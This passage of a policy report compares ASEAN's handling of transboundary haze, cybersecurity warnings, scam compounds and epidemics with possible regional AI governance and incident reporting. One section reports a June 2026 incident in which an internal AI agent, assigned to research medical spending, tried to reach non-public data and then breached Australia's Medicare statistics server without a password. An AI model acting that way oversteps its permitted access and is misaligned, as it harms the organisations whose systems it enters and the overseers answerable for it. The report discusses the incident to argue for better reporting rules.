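On 27 May 2025, members signed a separate agreement to establish the centre in Indonesia. It also needs six ratifications or approvals. According to EconoTimes' *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (2026), it was not in force in mid-November 2026. An ASEAN committee had acknowledged Vietnam's approval in July, and the Secretariat received Malaysia's document on 14 November, ten weeks after thick haze had reached Singapore. Bao's *新加坡将推动东盟设立跨境烟霾防控协调中心* (2026) reported that Fu told parliament on 3 November that Singapore would submit its document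 within days, and "strongly" urged others to follow. On 15 November, ASEAN's foreign ministers called for the centre to start work sooner, according to The Star's *Asean FMs urge speedy operationalisation of transboundary haze control hub* (2026).

ASEAN also set a target in a 2016 roadmap of making the region free of transboundary haze by 2020. Heavy smoke returned in 2019, and a second roadmap moved the target to 2030. CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to rethink its haze pact* (2026) reported that even before the worst of the 2026 season, experts doubted ASEAN could meet the new target without stronger enforcement. In September 2026 Malaysia proposed that members pool their scientific data and set up a permanent haze fund (AsiaOne, *Malaysia calls for science‑based co-operation and long‑term ASEAN funding*, 2026). The 2002 treaty already provides for a fund, but contributions to it are voluntary.

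The haze targets have the same weakness as ASEAN's AI guides, in that no government has to explain why it fell short. ASEAN can therefore postpone a haze target by ten years without consequences for any government.

### Why the fires continued

The most common explanation is non-interference and the design of the treaty. If members will not criticise or penalise one another, a government that fails to control its fires faces few consequences from abroad. This explanation fits the history fairly well, but it cannot be complete, because the fires came back even after Singapore began openly pressuring Indonesian companies in 2015. It also does not explain why Indonesia, which suffers most, has not done more for its own sake.

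The Malaysian political scientist Helena Varkkey argues in *The Haze Problem in Southeast Asia* (2016) that plantation companies have cultivated close ties with politicians and officials, who protect them from investigation and punishment. Many of the companies operating in Indonesia have Malaysian or Singaporean owners, so the governments of Malaysia and Singapore, which complain about the smoke, may also have reasons to be lenient. Varkkey sees non-interference mainly as a convenience for governments that would rather not confront powerful firms, and less as a cause of the problem.

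Some evidence supports her. Indonesia's environment ministry sued the pulpwood company Bumi Mekar Hijau for about 7.9 trillion rupiah over fires on its land in 2014. An appeal court awarded 78.5 billion, or about 1% of that. AsiaOne's *Thousands of hectares burnt on land owned by listed Indonesian firms* (November 2026) described a study that found extensive burning on the palm oil and pulpwood concessions of large listed companies. But a burnt concession does not show who lit the fire. Companies often blame farmers or fires that spread from neighbouring land, and they are sometimes right.

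A third group of explanations concerns what the Indonesian state can do. Fires start in thousands of remote places, official land maps overlap, and since about 2001 district governments have held many of Jakarta's former powers. Money also matters. In June 2026 the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, warned of a high risk of severe haze. Its reasons included Indonesian budget cuts, El Niño and demand for biofuel (CNA, *High risk of severe haze for rest of 2026 amid El Nino*, 2026). *Haze beckons as South-east Asia’s planters come under strain* (See, 2026) added that month that shrinking profits could push growers towards the cheapest way of clearing land.

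Weather explains much of the variation in haze from year to year. In *S-E Asia experiencing one of the worst haze episodes* (Ang, 2026), Ben Churchill, a regional director at the World Meteorological Organization, said the El Niño of 2026 was on track to be the strongest ever observed. But drought alone does not cause severe haze. Field and colleagues (2009) used airport visibility records to reconstruct Indonesian haze since 1960. They found that droughts had caused severe haze in Sumatra since at least the 1960s, but in Kalimantan only since the 1980s, after large numbers of settlers had moved there and begun to clear the forest. Earlier droughts of similar strength had left Kalimantan's air fairly clear. Rainfall largely determines when the worst fires happen, but drainage, clearing and weak law enforcement determine whether there is fuel and whether anyone lights it.

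Defenders of ASEAN judge the same history more favourably. Charusombat, for instance, argues that the region's haze institutions have improved step by step. Members moved from a cooperation plan in 1995 to an action plan, a treaty, two roadmaps and an agreement on the centre. They share satellite data on fires and have agreed on alert levels. Kao, ASEAN's secretary-general, said in November 2026 that he had never heard the leaders discuss haze so extensively.

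A related defence is that Indonesia would have refused a treaty with penalties, whereas the softer treaty ASEAN adopted kept it in the discussions until it ratified and offered to host the centre. This may well be true, and it is a good reason not to blame the drafters. But the improvements have nearly all been in meetings, texts and data. After almost three decades of them, the smoke was still so bad that the region's leaders were discussing it extensively.

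The June report correctly predicted a severe season two months before the worst burning began, though other forecasters were less successful. In September, *Haze caused by many factors, but repeat of 2015 crisis unlikely* (Begum, 2026) quoted experts who said El Niño had started too late in the year to match 2015. Singapore then had its longest run of unhealthy air since the 2015 crisis. Better forecasts would help schools and hospitals prepare, but they would not give companies a reason to stop burning.

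### What changed after 2015

Indonesia changed its policies considerably after the 2015 fires. President Joko Widodo set up an agency in January 2016 to restore about two million hectares of peat, partly by blocking the canals that drain it. His government restricted new clearing on peat, suspended new permits for oil palm plantations from 2018 to 2021, and turned a temporary ban on clearing primary forest into a permanent one. He also threatened to dismiss local military and police commanders who let fires spread.

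The official figures show much less burning afterwards, but they also show how much depends on the weather.

| Year | Area burnt in Indonesia (million hectares) | Weather in the dry season |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.61 | Strong El Niño |
| 2016 | 0.44 | Wet |
| 2017 | 0.17 | Fairly wet |
| 2018 | 0.53 | Somewhat dry |
| 2019 | 1.65 | Very dry |
| 2020 | 0.30 | Wet |
| 2021 | 0.36 | Wet |
| 2022 | 0.20 | Wet |
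| 2023 | 1.16 | El Niño |
| 2024 | 0.38 | Near normal |
| 2026, to the end of October | 2.88 (satellite monitor, not official) | Very strong El Niño |

The burnt area averaged 1.81 million hectares in the dry years (2015, 2019 and 2023) and 0.32 million in the wet years (2016, 2020, 2021 and 2022). The improvement between 2015 and 2022 therefore mostly reflects higher rainfall rather than policy.

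Comparing dry years with one another is fairer. The area burned fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2019 and by a further 30% between 2019 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the droughts differed, but two successive falls are hard to explain by luck alone, so Indonesian policy probably made a real difference.

The improvement did not last. By the end of October 2026, the monitoring group Nusantara Atlas had detected 2.88 million hectares of burnt land, more than it had detected in all of 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires burned through nearly 2.9 million ha* (2026). Its founder, David Gaveau, called the figure conservative because smoke had hidden some of the damage from satellites. The figure is not directly comparable with the official one for 2015 because the satellite images were different then. The Indonesian government's latest published figure at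 that point was 202,000 hectares, for the period to the end of July.

An extreme drought might have overwhelmed even a well-funded prevention programme. But the peat agency's mandate had also run out at the end of 2024, and the government had cut budgets. The gains of 2019 and 2023 seem to have depended on spending and political attention that no ASEAN rule obliged Indonesia to maintain.

ASEAN deserves only a small share of the credit for the better years. The treaty became binding on Indonesia on 21 March 2015, and the most destructive fires since 1997–98 broke out a few months later. The Indonesian government introduced the reforms that followed, after the fires had cost the country $16 billion. Neighbours' complaints may have added to Indonesia's embarrassment, and shared satellite data helped officials find fires. The record might have been even worse without the treaty, but nothing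 in the timing suggests that the legal duty itself changed what Indonesia did.

### Singapore acts alone

Singapore's parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act in 2014, when Indonesia had still not ratified the treaty. The Act covers companies that cause or condone fires abroad if the smoke keeps Singapore's air in the unhealthy range for 24 hours or more. A guilty company can be fined up to S$100,000 a day, to a maximum of S$2 million. Because the law targets companies and not the Indonesian state, Singapore did not need ASEAN's consent and could claim it was not interfering in a neighbour's affairs.

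Indonesia did not entirely accept that claim. In 2016 Singapore obtained a court warrant against the director of an Indonesian company who had failed to appear for an interview, and Indonesia's foreign ministry protested.

Singapore has used the Act in two haze crises. In 2015 its National Environment Agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies. On 16 October 2026 it sent notices to seven companies, about a week after the bad air in Singapore on 8 and 9 October that it had linked to them. It added three more Indonesian companies on 19 October. Three of the first seven, including Bumi Mekar Hijau, had also received notices in 2015, and Ng (2026) reported in *NEA has sent legal notices to 7 companies under haze law* that those cases were still open eleven years later.

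These notices told companies to put out fires and submit plans, but ignoring them carried no penalty. On 23 October the agency wrote to ten companies based in Singapore, including Asia Pulp & Paper and Wilmar International, whose representatives risked a fine of up to S$5,000 or a month in prison if they did not respond. All ten acknowledged the letters within three days and most promised to cooperate, according to *All 10 S’pore-based firms acknowledge NEA notices on haze law* (Hamzah, 2026). The companies' presence in Singapore and the small penalty their representatives faced apparently achieved more in those three days than years of correspondence with companies in Sumatra.

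No company has paid a fine for causing haze under the Act, and by the end of October 2026 Singapore had not prosecuted one, according to CNA's *The challenges facing Singapore's haze law* (2026). The main obstacle is evidence. Satellites show where a fire is, but investigators also need to know which company holds the land, who controls that company and what its managers did, and most of the relevant records are in Indonesia. Until November, Singapore also had to physically deliver legal documents to foreign companies.

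The probability that a company will have to pay a fine matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose that burning saves a company S$1 million and the fine is S$2 million. If the company cares only about money, the threat deters it when the probability of paying is above one half. With a fine of S$20 million, any probability above 5% would be enough. But if the company believes that the probability is zero, as the record since 2014 might suggest, a fine of any size will fail to deter it.

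Parliament amended the Act on 4 November 2026 to address this problem. The government used an urgent procedure so that members could debate and pass the bill in one sitting, and they approved it unanimously after about six hours. *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026) describes the changes. Officials can now order a suspected company to appoint private investigators whom the officials have chosen, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$20 million. Officials can also serve documents by email, arrest people who are in Singapore, hold trials without the accused, and act before the smoke arrives.

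*Singapore's stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies 'corporate pariahs'* (Begum, 2026) cites lawyers and researchers who said the law could push companies to audit their supply chains. This may work, since many plantation groups raise money and sell their products through Singapore. According to *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial* (CNA, 2026), Fu herself said the law was "not a silver bullet", and a company with no business in Singapore still has little to fear from it. Malaysia, which also suffers from the smoke, said in October that it had no plans for legal action. Indonesia and Singapore agreed on 27 October to set up a joint working group, which could help with evidence if Indonesia is willing to share it.

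### How far the comparison with AI holds

Haze and dangerous AI pose the same basic incentive problem. A plantation company saves money by burning, while people elsewhere breathe the smoke. Similarly, a data centre in Johor can save money on security, but the victims of a stolen model could be anywhere. Varkkey's argument also applies to AI, even without corruption, because Malaysian officials have good reason to be patient with companies that bring in so much investment.

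The haze record therefore suggests that turning the 2024 Guide into a treaty would not be enough. ASEAN members accepted legal duties to prevent fires and share information, but nobody judged whether they complied and there was no penalty if they didn't. Indonesia changed its practices mainly when its own losses became intolerable, and relaxed its efforts as the memory of those losses faded. A binding AI agreement of the same design would probably produce more meetings and better data, and perhaps a coordinating centre, though the centre might not open until the 2040s.

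The haze treaty shows only that legal force is not sufficient to make a treaty effective. The treaty was both vague and unenforced, and it is impossible to tell from its record which weakness did more damage. A precise duty, such as publishing the burnt area every month, might have had some effect even without penalties. Haze is also a single case, and some other treaties have clearly changed how governments behave.

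AI is also harder to monitor than haze. Satellite images of fires are public, yet Singapore still struggled to prove who was responsible. Satellite images can also show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Without inspections or reports from the operator, an AI treaty would leave neighbouring countries unable even to tell that something was wrong.

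Haze also recurs, with major episodes in 1997, 2006, 2013, 2015, 2019 and 2026, and rain eventually puts out every fire. Governments have learned slowly, but they have been able to try policies, watch the results and try again. They could not do this after an irreversible loss of control over an AI system. The closest equivalents to an ordinary haze season are smaller incidents, such as AI agents exceeding their instructions, but governments can learn from these only if they hear about them.

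The source of the danger also differs. Indonesia is a member of ASEAN, so its neighbours can at least raise haze at every summit, but no ASEAN treaty binds the home governments of frontier AI developers. Singapore's Act is more relevant than the regional treaty because it shows how a small state can reach foreign companies through their local offices, customers and banks. A similar law could penalise an AI developer that sells in Singapore for harm caused by decisions made in California. It would face the same difficulty with evidence and, like other conditions on sales, would do little about open-weight models.

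AI should at least be easier to monitor than fires. Indonesia has to watch thousands of companies and a great many small farmers, any of whom can start a fire with a match. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and the data centres large enough to host one need planning permission, a grid connection and imported chips, so a government could begin with a fairly short list of companies and sites.

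## Cybersecurity: shared warnings and incident reports

A government with a list of companies and data centres knows where to look for trouble but not when it has started. Someone inside the organisation has to report it, and often has good reasons not to. ASEAN's members have dealt with the same problem in cybersecurity for about two decades. They have built a regional channel for warnings, though no ASEAN rule requires anyone to use it.

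### How a warning travels

Suppose criminals break into a Manila hospital's computers through a flaw in its remote-access software, and hospitals in Bangkok and Hanoi use the same software. For a warning to protect those hospitals, the Manila hospital has to tell the Philippine computer emergency response team (CERT), a group of specialists who help victims and issue alerts. The Philippine team has to tell its Thai and Vietnamese counterparts, either directly or through the ASEAN Regional CERT in Singapore. Those teams then have to warn the hospitals in their countries, which have to fix the flaw.

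| Step | Is it required? | What can stop the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Victim to national team | In some countries, for operators of vital systems | The victim has not noticed the attack, or fears lawsuits and lost customers |
| National team to other national teams | No | Secrecy, a police investigation, or distrust of a neighbour |
| National team to the Regional CERT | No | The same, plus doubts about who else will read the report |
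| Receiving team to possible victims | Depends on national law | Out-of-date contacts or too few staff |
| Possible victims fix the flaw | Sometimes, for vital systems | Cost, neglect, or fear of interrupting a service |

The legal duties apply mainly to the first step, and they vary by country. Singapore gives operators of critical infrastructure two hours to report a serious incident. Malaysia requires immediate notice, with the main details within six hours. The *Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026–2030* (ASEAN, 2026) lists six members that have adopted laws or regulations to protect critical infrastructure and three, Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines, that have only drafts. It has no entry for Myanmar or Timor-Leste. The Manila hospital would have to tell the Philippine privacy regulator about stolen patient records, but the regulator's job is to protect the patients rather than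 to warn a hospital in Hanoi.

Response teams can also limit who sees a warning, commonly by marking it with a traffic-light colour. Red restricts the warning to the people who receive it, while amber lets them share it within their own organisation and with clients who need it. These limits encourage teams to share warnings, but they can also keep a warning from the people who need it most.

A chain of voluntary steps can often fail even if each step usually works. If the report, its transfer abroad, the local alert and the repair each succeed four times in five, the whole chain succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Software makers and security companies also warn their customers directly, so the hospital in Hanoi may hear about a flaw in a popular product even if no warning comes from Manila. These warnings help much less when only the victim and one foreign AI developer could know what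 happened.

### What ASEAN built by consensus

In September 2018, ASEAN's ministers subscribed "in principle" to eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which a UN group of government experts had agreed in 2015. One norm is that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Another is that they should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits a country's critical infrastructure. The norms are voluntary, and words such as "knowingly" and "appropriate" are loose enough that a government can easily decide it has complied.

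ASEAN adopted a plan for implementing the norms in November 2021 and finished a checklist in September 2024. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that the checklist divides the actions for each norm into policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy, and suggests training for them. The checklist gives small governments a practical list of tasks, but it took about four years to produce. The new strategy still includes regular reviews of whether members carry out those tasks only as a possible project.

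The Regional CERT took longer. Members had agreed on its eight functions by 2019, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Establishment of ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)*. They approved its operating rules in February 2023, and Singapore opened the CERT's premises in October 2024. The secure channel for sharing information began operating in May 2025.

The Regional CERT passes information between national teams, keeps a network of contacts, runs exercises and training, and works with companies and universities. None of its eight functions gives it power over anyone. A task force guides it under a coordinator from a different country each term. The national teams still handle attacks, and the Regional CERT is meant to complement their work.

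Singapore solved the funding problem by agreeing to host the team and provide US$10.1 million over ten years, or about a million dollars a year. Here one capable member did something for all the others, and ASEAN AI SAFE would benefit from a similar sponsor. But a million dollars a year would not pay for many specialists who could examine a frontier model.

ASEAN's oldest practical exercise is an annual drill that Singapore hosts for computer emergency response teams. The twentieth, in October 2025, brought 36 responders from the ten older members, Timor-Leste and five partner countries to Singapore, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025). They practised defending the devices that connect office networks to the internet and responded to a simulated attack on several countries' vital systems. They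 also used the new sharing channel in an exercise for the first time.

### Activity and results

By its own count, ASEAN had completed 17 of the 19 initiatives in its previous cybersecurity strategy (2021 to 2025) by June 2025 and partly completed the other two. A Japan-supported training centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials by July 2025, and a centre in Singapore had trained 2,033 senior officials. Some officials may have attended both.

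These figures mostly measure activity. ASEAN's list of achievements doesn't record how many incidents members reported to one another, how long warnings took to arrive, or whether a warning led anyone to stop an attack. One of the two unfinished initiatives, a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure, was probably the part of the strategy that would be most useful in an emergency.

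The strategy for 2026 to 2030 also implies that the channel is not yet good enough for a crisis. The Star's *Malaysia leads Asean cybersecurity charge* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, called for the strategy to prioritise real-time collaboration on incidents. According to the final text, ASEAN needs better information sharing "in moments of crisis", and different definitions and procedures can slow a response. Its proposed remedies include a feasibility study on regional crisis response and a suggestion that members "consider" a common template for reporting incidents, which they still lacked twenty years after the first joint drill.

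International rankings are more favourable. The 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam in the highest of its five tiers. But the index mainly measures whether a country has suitable laws, institutions and training. In June 2024, three months before the index came out, ransomware disabled one of Indonesia's temporary national data centres, disrupting more than 200 government bodies and passport checks at airports. Officials admitted that most of the data there had no backup.

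A bank theft in 2016 shows what can happen when a warning is not shared. In late 2015, Vietnam's Tien Phong Bank stopped an attempt to steal more than €1 million through forged orders on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. In February 2016, hackers used forged SWIFT orders to take $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and send it to accounts in Manila. Tien Phong disclosed the earlier attempt publicly only in May 2016, after questions from Reuters.

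The response was also slow. Bangladesh asked the bank in Manila to stop the payments, but the request arrived on a public holiday, and the branch paid out most of the money the next day. Much of it then disappeared into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. Bangladesh's finance minister learned of the theft from the press about a month after it happened. An earlier warning from Vietnam might not have protected Bangladesh's central bank, whose network was poorly secured, but other banks could have used it to check their own systems.

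Voluntary cooperation has given ASEAN's members a channel that could carry such a warning within hours, and officials who have practised using it together. But the Vietnamese bank would still have had to report the incident first, and there is little sign that ASEAN's drills and training have made victims more willing to disclose something embarrassing.

### Scam compounds

Better warnings also help little if the government responsible for dealing with the danger cannot or will not act. Since about 2020, criminal groups have run large online fraud operations from guarded compounds, especially in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Recruiters lured many of the workers with false job offers, and guards keep them from leaving. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates of at least 120,000 people held in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

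The losses fall largely on people in other countries. Thais lost 79.5 billion baht (about US$2.3 billion) to online fraud between 2022 and 2024, and victims in Singapore lost more than S$385 million in the first half of 2024, though not all of this went to the compounds. The money pays for protection. Armed groups control much of the Myanmar border where compounds operate, and Cambodia has repeatedly denied accusations that its officials tolerate them.

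ASEAN has responded with a working group, a plan against human trafficking and, in January 2026, a guide to anti-scam policy. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Endorses New Guidelines at 2026 Digital Ministers Meeting* (2026) describes the guide. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN enhances fight against cybercrime, online scams* reports that in May the ASEAN chair welcomed further work on cross-border cooperation and help for victims. These measures can help police find the right colleague abroad and help banks recognise fraud.

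Individual governments, using their own powers, took the most visible actions against the compounds. In February 2025, after criminals had trafficked a Chinese actor through its territory, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several border areas in Myanmar. More than 7,000 people left the compounds there over the following weeks. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, which denies wrongdoing, and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin.

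Even this pressure had limited effects. Satellite images showed new construction at some of the Myanmar compounds within months, and operators replaced their lost connections with satellite internet. The compounds' locations were widely known, so a lack of warnings was not the main problem. A dangerous AI system running on servers in an area without effective government could present the same problem. A neighbour would again have to look for something it controlled, such as a power line or a payment.

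### Why victims keep quiet

Companies often have a financial reason to hide an attack. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month an attack was discovered, the company's share price fell by about 0.7% if it had disclosed the attack and by about 3.6% if it had withheld it. The companies seem to have hidden the more serious attacks, which others most need to know about.

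A government whose systems have failed has a similar incentive. Suppose that it loses 5 units by reporting the failure, through embarrassment, lost business and staff time. It gains 2 units, perhaps because others offer advice, and each of the ten other ASEAN members gains 1 unit because it can fix the same flaw.

- Benefit to all eleven members: 2 + 10 × 1 = 12
- Net benefit to the region: 12 − 5 = 7
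- Net benefit to the reporting state: 2 − 5 = −3

The region would gain 7 from the report, but the state that has to make it would lose 3, so that state does not report. ASEAN can change this result in several ways, some of which do not require a binding rule.

| Arrangement | What changes | Advantage of reporting over silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −3 |
| Confidential reports | The cost falls from 5 to 1.5 | +0.5 |
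| Free expert help for those who report | The reporter's benefit rises from 2 to 6 | +1 |
| Only those who report receive the others' reports | A silent state loses reports worth 10 | +7 |
| Legal duty with a fine of 20 and a 20% chance of discovery | Silence has an expected cost of 4 | +1 |

Confidentiality works only if the reporter trusts it. If a leak would restore the full loss of 5, a 15% chance of a leak is enough to make silence the better choice again. Some incidents are also hard to disguise. A confidential report about a national health database in a small country would be easy to trace, and removing the details that identify the victim may also remove those that help other countries defend themselves.

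Mutual exchange has the largest effect in the table, but it is difficult to maintain. Suppose that each of the eleven members has one incident a year. If all of them report, each gains 7. A member that hides its incident but still receives the other ten reports gains 10, so it has a reason to cheat. The threat of exclusion removes this advantage only if the others have more than a 30% chance of catching it in time to withhold their reports. They may never catch it, because they can't tell a state that hides its incidents from one that had none.

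With the same figures, however, even a group of five ASEAN members would benefit from exchanging reports, since each would receive four from the others and have a net gain of 1. Five governments that trust one another could therefore begin without waiting for a consensus. They would still have to decide whether to warn outsiders too, because attackers may use an unwarned weak neighbour's computers against the group.

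As with Singapore's haze law, a legal duty to report affects the decision only if someone might discover and punish a failure to report. SWIFT's customers already had a contractual duty to report suspected fraud before the Bangladesh theft, yet SWIFT said that a bank in Ecuador had not told it about a similar theft that took place in January 2015. In the example, the chance of discovery multiplied by the fine must exceed 3 to make reporting the better choice. Each member state could set such a fine in its own law.

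Expert help is the option that best suits ASEAN's present powers. The Regional CERT could offer a team of investigators within a day to any member that reports a serious attack, and Singapore or Japan might pay for it. Members would then benefit from reporting attacks, and no government would have to accept inspectors it had not invited.

### The Medicare breach

After an AI incident, the AI's developer may know what happened when the victim and the victim's government do not. In the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, while Australia did not know that anything was wrong.

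Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency. Early on 19 June it found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out its instructions without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

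The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, so the company took up to 54 days to find it. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

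Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint was fair about the 29 days, and a duty to report promptly would have been the obvious remedy for them. But most of the delay came earlier, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents. OpenAI also deserves some credit for reporting a breach that Australia might never have found by itself.

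### What an ASEAN government could have demanded

If the agent had broken into a health ministry's server in Laos, no ASEAN text would have required OpenAI to tell anyone there. The 2025 Expanded Guide doesn't specify who should receive reports or by when, and the UN norms apply to states, not companies. Laos could have asked the United States for help under those norms, but only after learning of the breach.

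National law might have helped a little more in some other member states. Several ASEAN countries require notice of a personal data breach within about three days, but the duty falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data. In this case that was the hacked agency, which would not have known about the breach. Vietnam's AI law gives developers duties when a serious incident occurs, but it is less clear whether it would cover an internal test in California of an agent that nobody had offered for sale in Vietnam.

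Once it knew, an ASEAN government could have demanded the agent's records, opened a criminal investigation or threatened to stop buying OpenAI's products. The company offered Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and it might well have offered Laos the same. But Laos would have had fewer experts to check the evidence and a much smaller market to threaten OpenAI with. In Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Singapore's digital minister said that countries may depend on AI systems they do not control, and have limited visibility when something goes wrong.

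Without a treaty, ASEAN's members could put the same clause in their government contracts with AI developers, requiring notice within, say, 72 hours of discovering that a model has entered a system in the region without permission. The EU and some US states have put reporting deadlines into law, so the largest developers already need staff who can meet them.

The Regional CERT could also deal with the last part of the Australian delay. It already has the job of keeping a network of contacts, so a developer that did not know whom to call in Laos could send a report to Singapore at any hour. The CERT would then have to find a responsible official in Laos and make sure the message had arrived. This would require round-the-clock staff but no new legal powers.

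### Singapore's proposal and the aviation model

At an online meeting on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was joined by leaders from the European Commission and other countries that in September had backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. Among other measures, the call urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

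Under Wong's plan, interested countries would first agree on categories of incidents and what to record about each. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and would consider a wider system only after testing what worked. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he wanted to include near misses. He also wanted reports from governments and businesses that use AI, because most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers.

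The pilot would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Singapore made the proposal outside ASEAN, to a group in which a few willing countries can start work, so a reluctant ASEAN member can't block it. A month earlier, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had argued that countries could agree on incident reporting even if they regulate AI differently. He wanted channels that stay open "even when competition is intense", according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

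Wong's model was aviation, where a disaster had shown the value of learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

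The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA rather than to the regulator, which could punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty. The system makes reporting less risky and gives the reporter something in return. These are two of the changes that made reporting worthwhile in the example with eleven states.

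Near misses are a sensible starting point for AI incident reporting because they are easier to admit than real harm. A hospital that stopped an AI agent from changing prescriptions could report the incident at little risk to itself, and other hospitals could check whether their agents behave the same way. Common incident categories would also help ASEAN officials judge how urgent a warning is.

However, voluntary reports are only one part of aviation safety. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an international flight crashes must investigate and notify the other countries concerned, including those where the aircraft was registered and designed. A crash is also hard to hide, whereas OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find what its agent had done. In September, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime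 like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She seemed to mean this wider system, not just voluntary reporting.

The American waiver helps pilots because they could otherwise lose their licences. A promise of immunity doesn't help a developer that faces no penalty for failing to report incidents. Any government that joins Wong's pilot programme could change this by requiring developers that sell in its country to report serious incidents, fining those that hide them, and waiving some other penalties for those that report promptly.

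## Epidemics: pooled supplies and emergency response

Reporting an outbreak promptly helps only if someone can act on the report. ASEAN's two largest tests of its ability to respond were SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 from 2020. During COVID-19, ASEAN health officials exchanged information within days, but member governments closed borders and bought vaccines separately, and most joint help came late.

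### SARS in 2003

SARS is a severe pneumonia that spread from southern China in early 2003. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert on 12 March. ASEAN's health ministers met their Chinese, Japanese and South Korean counterparts on 26 April, and ASEAN's leaders met in Bangkok on 29 April, 48 days after the alert.

The ministers' measures were unusually specific. According to ASEAN's *Special Meeting on SARS, 2003* (2003), each country would name a contact point, join an emergency hotline and share details of cases on a common form. It would also screen passengers before departure and stop anyone with suspected SARS from travelling. In their own declaration (ASEAN, 2003), the leaders endorsed these steps, created a ministerial task force and promised to keep their borders open. By June the hotline and contact points were in place, and the ministers declared the region free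 of SARS, according to a joint statement (ASEAN, 2003).

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Struggles to Be Effective in Its COVID-19 Response* recalls that observers praised ASEAN for helping to contain SARS and for showing that it could be more than a "talk shop". The dates suggest that ASEAN played a smaller role. Health workers isolated the region's last case on 11 May, only twelve days after the leaders met. The forum on standard airport procedures took place on 15 and 16 May, when there were no cases left to detect. Hospitals and quarantine officers in Singapore and Vietnam had done most of the containment work before then. SARS was also easier to contain than COVID-19, because people mostly spread it after they were visibly ill.

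The Bangkok meeting probably mattered more for diplomacy. China had hidden the extent of its outbreak until that month. At the meeting, its premier briefed the ASEAN leaders on China's measures against SARS and said WHO could inspect any hospital it chose, according to Inter Press Service.

### COVID-19

ASEAN had better channels for health warnings by 2020. Its Secretariat first received a report about the new virus on 3 January, ten days before Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. According to ASEAN, disease control officials were exchanging daily updates and messaging one another in real time by late January. *ASEAN Health Sector's Collective Response to Covid-19* (Fernando, 2020) adds that they received a regional risk assessment three times a week.

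The leaders were slower, holding a special summit by video on 14 April, 75 days after WHO declared an international emergency. They promised timely and transparent information and agreed to consider a standard procedure for health emergencies, according to CARI's *Special Update ASEAN Summit and ASEAN+3 Summit on COVID-19*.

| Date | ASEAN together | Governments separately |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Health officials exchange daily updates | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
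| March to early April 2020 | Health ministers confer on 7 April | Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Indonesia shut out most foreigners |
| 14 April 2020 | Leaders hold a special summit | Most borders are already closed |
| June to November 2020 | Leaders set up a response fund and a medical reserve | Richer members negotiate with vaccine makers |
| December 2020 to March 2021 | Members set aside US$10.5 million for vaccines | Most members start vaccinating, Singapore first |
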